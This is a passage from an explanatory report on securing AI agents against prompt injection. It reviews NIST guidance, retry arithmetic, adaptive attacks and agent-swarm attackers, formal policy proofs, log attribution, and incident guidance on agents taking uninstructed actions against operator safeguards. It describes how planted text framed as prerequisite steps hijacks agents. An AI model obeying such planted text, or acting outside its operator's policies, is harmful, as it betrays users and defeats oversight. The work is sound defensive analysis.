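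NIST says in its FAQ that the overlays will be optional. NIST's *COSAiS Use Cases* says that SP 800-53 can manage risks to AI with methods similar to those used for any software. This is true of stolen credentials and the payment gate, but less so of input validation, because a valid email can still mislead a model.

The people writing an agent overlay will at least have a fuller list of attacks to work from. The outline maps controls to the 2025 edition of NIST's attack taxonomy, and *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) is a draft of its successor. According to NIST (2026), the draft focuses on attacks against agents and has a new index of them. The public can comment on it until 18 December.

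### Attackers who can try again

Most published evidence about agents consists of attack success rates, the share of trials in which an attack works. A rate of 1% sounds low, but a thief can send many invoices and needs only one to succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Attempts | p = 1% | p = 0.3% |
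|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.0% |
| 300 | 95.1% | 59.4% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 95.0% |

Real attempts are not fully independent. An average success rate of 1% could mean that an attack always works in one scenario in a hundred and never works in the others, in which case repeating it in a safe scenario would achieve nothing. But attackers can learn from failed attempts, which makes later ones more likely to succeed than the formula assumes.

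Even an unchanged request can succeed on a later attempt. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) examines jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its own rules. When the researchers repeated unchanged requests, they measured a success rate of 100% by checking only for refusal phrases, 50% by having a model grade the answers, and 42% by an informal manual review. A success rate therefore means little unless researchers also report how many attempts they allowed and how they judged success.

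Even if no attack succeeds in n independent trials, the true success rate could be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95% confidence level. No attack succeeded against APPA in 720 trials on AgentThreatBench, but that count alone is compatible with a success rate of 0.4%. At that rate, a thief sending 500 invoices would have an 87% chance of at least one success. The case for APPA is stronger than this because it also rests on fixed rules about labels.

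### Attackers who adapt

A benchmark with fixed attacks measures how well a defence handles attacks written before the attacker had seen it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) tested 12 defences against attackers that could study each defence and refine their texts. Some attackers were programs that repeatedly proposed texts, scored the results and revised the best ones. Others were people in an online competition with more than 500 participants. Most of the defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations, but these adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

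One defence repeated the user's request after any outside text, to keep the model's attention on the task. A successful attack presented its actions as steps the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Repeating the request did not prevent this, because the attack appeared to serve that request.

Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* that fixed attacks had largely stopped working on new models by mid-2025. Fewer than 1% of the human-written attacks reused from one public competition now succeed against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

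To find out whether the problem had been solved, Kurakin and colleagues built an attacker from teams of AI agents that shared notes and their best results. They gave it 100 scenarios in which it had to trigger a harmless but unrelated tool call. In one, a user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the planted text tries to make the agent log someone's vital signs. They chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass simply by recognising danger.

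The attacks worked even on models that had seemed robust, and more capable attackers did better against every model tested. Kurakin and colleagues had switched off the protections that surround Gemini, so their results apply to the models, not to complete products. But a company's evidence about an unchanged model can become outdated when attackers get better tools.

A low success rate for fixed attacks may also be due to the model rather than the defence. *AutoDojo* (2026) reports a rate of only 0.3% for Claude Haiku 4.5 with no defence. Adaptive attacks regained some success against most of the defences that had stopped the fixed ones.

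Test results can exaggerate how much worse defences perform against adaptive attacks than against fixed ones. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), adaptive attacks succeeded as much as 50% of the time against defences that fixed attacks rarely beat. But the researchers tested the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, so part of the increase may come from using cases that were harder to defend.

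Checks outside the model have done better in at least one adaptive test. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that Progent reduced the attack success rate from 25.8% to 4.2%, and that attacks disguised to suit its policy succeeded 2.6% of the time. The share of tasks completed also fell, from about 45% to 26%. The test covered one weak model and one family of attacks, and it left out attacks, such as the thief's invoice, that use only tools the policy already allows.

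### What a proof depends on

A proof can cover every attacker at once, including those who retry and adapt, provided its assumptions hold. Zhou and Zhang give a condition for correctly enforcing a policy that someone has approved:

α(ℰ(M(P))) ⊆ ⟦P⟧

P is the approved policy, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. ℰ gives the effects those controls allow, α translates the effects into the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is everything the policy permits. The condition therefore requires the system to allow nothing the policy forbids.

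Software can check this automatically if three conditions hold. The policy and the tool descriptions must be written in a logic simple enough that a program can always reach an answer. The translation must include every resource that a call could affect. The agent must have no unmonitored route to the same effects. The payment gate can meet all three conditions. A change to a tool can invalidate the proof, for example if an update makes the email tool forward messages to another service.

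The proof begins with P, so it can't establish that P expresses what the user permitted. Zhou and Zhang treat that as a separate obligation. CaMeL's guarantee has the same limit, since it covers only policies that someone has written. Formal methods can therefore support the claim about approval records but not the claim about what an entitled person asked for.

In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025) offers another proof, arguing that no set of guardrails can robustly protect an AI system against adversarial prompts. The proof adapts Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which showed that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. NIST (2026) presented the result as support for continually monitoring and updating AI systems, which is sensible advice for any part of an assurance case that depends on the model. Vassilev's result gives no reason to doubt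 the gate's check of the approval record, because the gate doesn't have to recognise adversarial prompts.

### What the logs leave out

Logs are the main evidence after something has gone wrong. Suppose the agent puts a payment to Hartley on hold after reading two emails that ask it to, one from the director and one from a rival supplier. A complete log contains both emails, the model's output and the tool call, but it does not show which email caused the hold. If it was the director's, the agent carried out a legitimate order, but if it was the rival's, the rival stopped a payment without authority, and the agent might obey the rival again tomorrow when the director has said nothing.

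Running the agent again without one email can fail to show that the email caused an action, because another email may have been enough to cause the same action. The test also requires the same version of the model, which its provider may have withdrawn, and many repetitions, because the output varies. Digital signatures can prove that nobody has altered the log, but not that the log recorded every cause.

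A company could also comply with European logging requirements by recording what happened, without establishing whose text led to it. Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, and the European standards body ETSI includes logging of system and user actions in its baseline security requirements for AI.

Official incident guidance relies on the missing information. In a TechRadar column of 3 December, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) objects that NIST's playbook leaves victims exposed. The playbook is probably *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), published in October by NIST, NSA and CISA. Townsend (2026) describes that document in similar terms in *US Agencies Detail Incident Response Practices for Rogue AI Agents*. It is mainly for organisations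 that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.

NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's policies or safeguards. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed it, so an action caused by prompt injection counts as instructed. To classify an incident, an investigator must therefore know whose text caused the action. Their document makes collecting and analysing evidence one of its ten practices, but NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) still lists monitoring and evidence collection among areas for future work.

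In the command case, the theft of the ledger would not be a control incident, because the supplier's text contained an instruction to carry it out. The account-number case is less clear, because the thief gave false information but no instruction. In the vague-request case, closing the old entries was uninstructed only if "clear the backlog" did not cover it, and nobody can determine that from a log.
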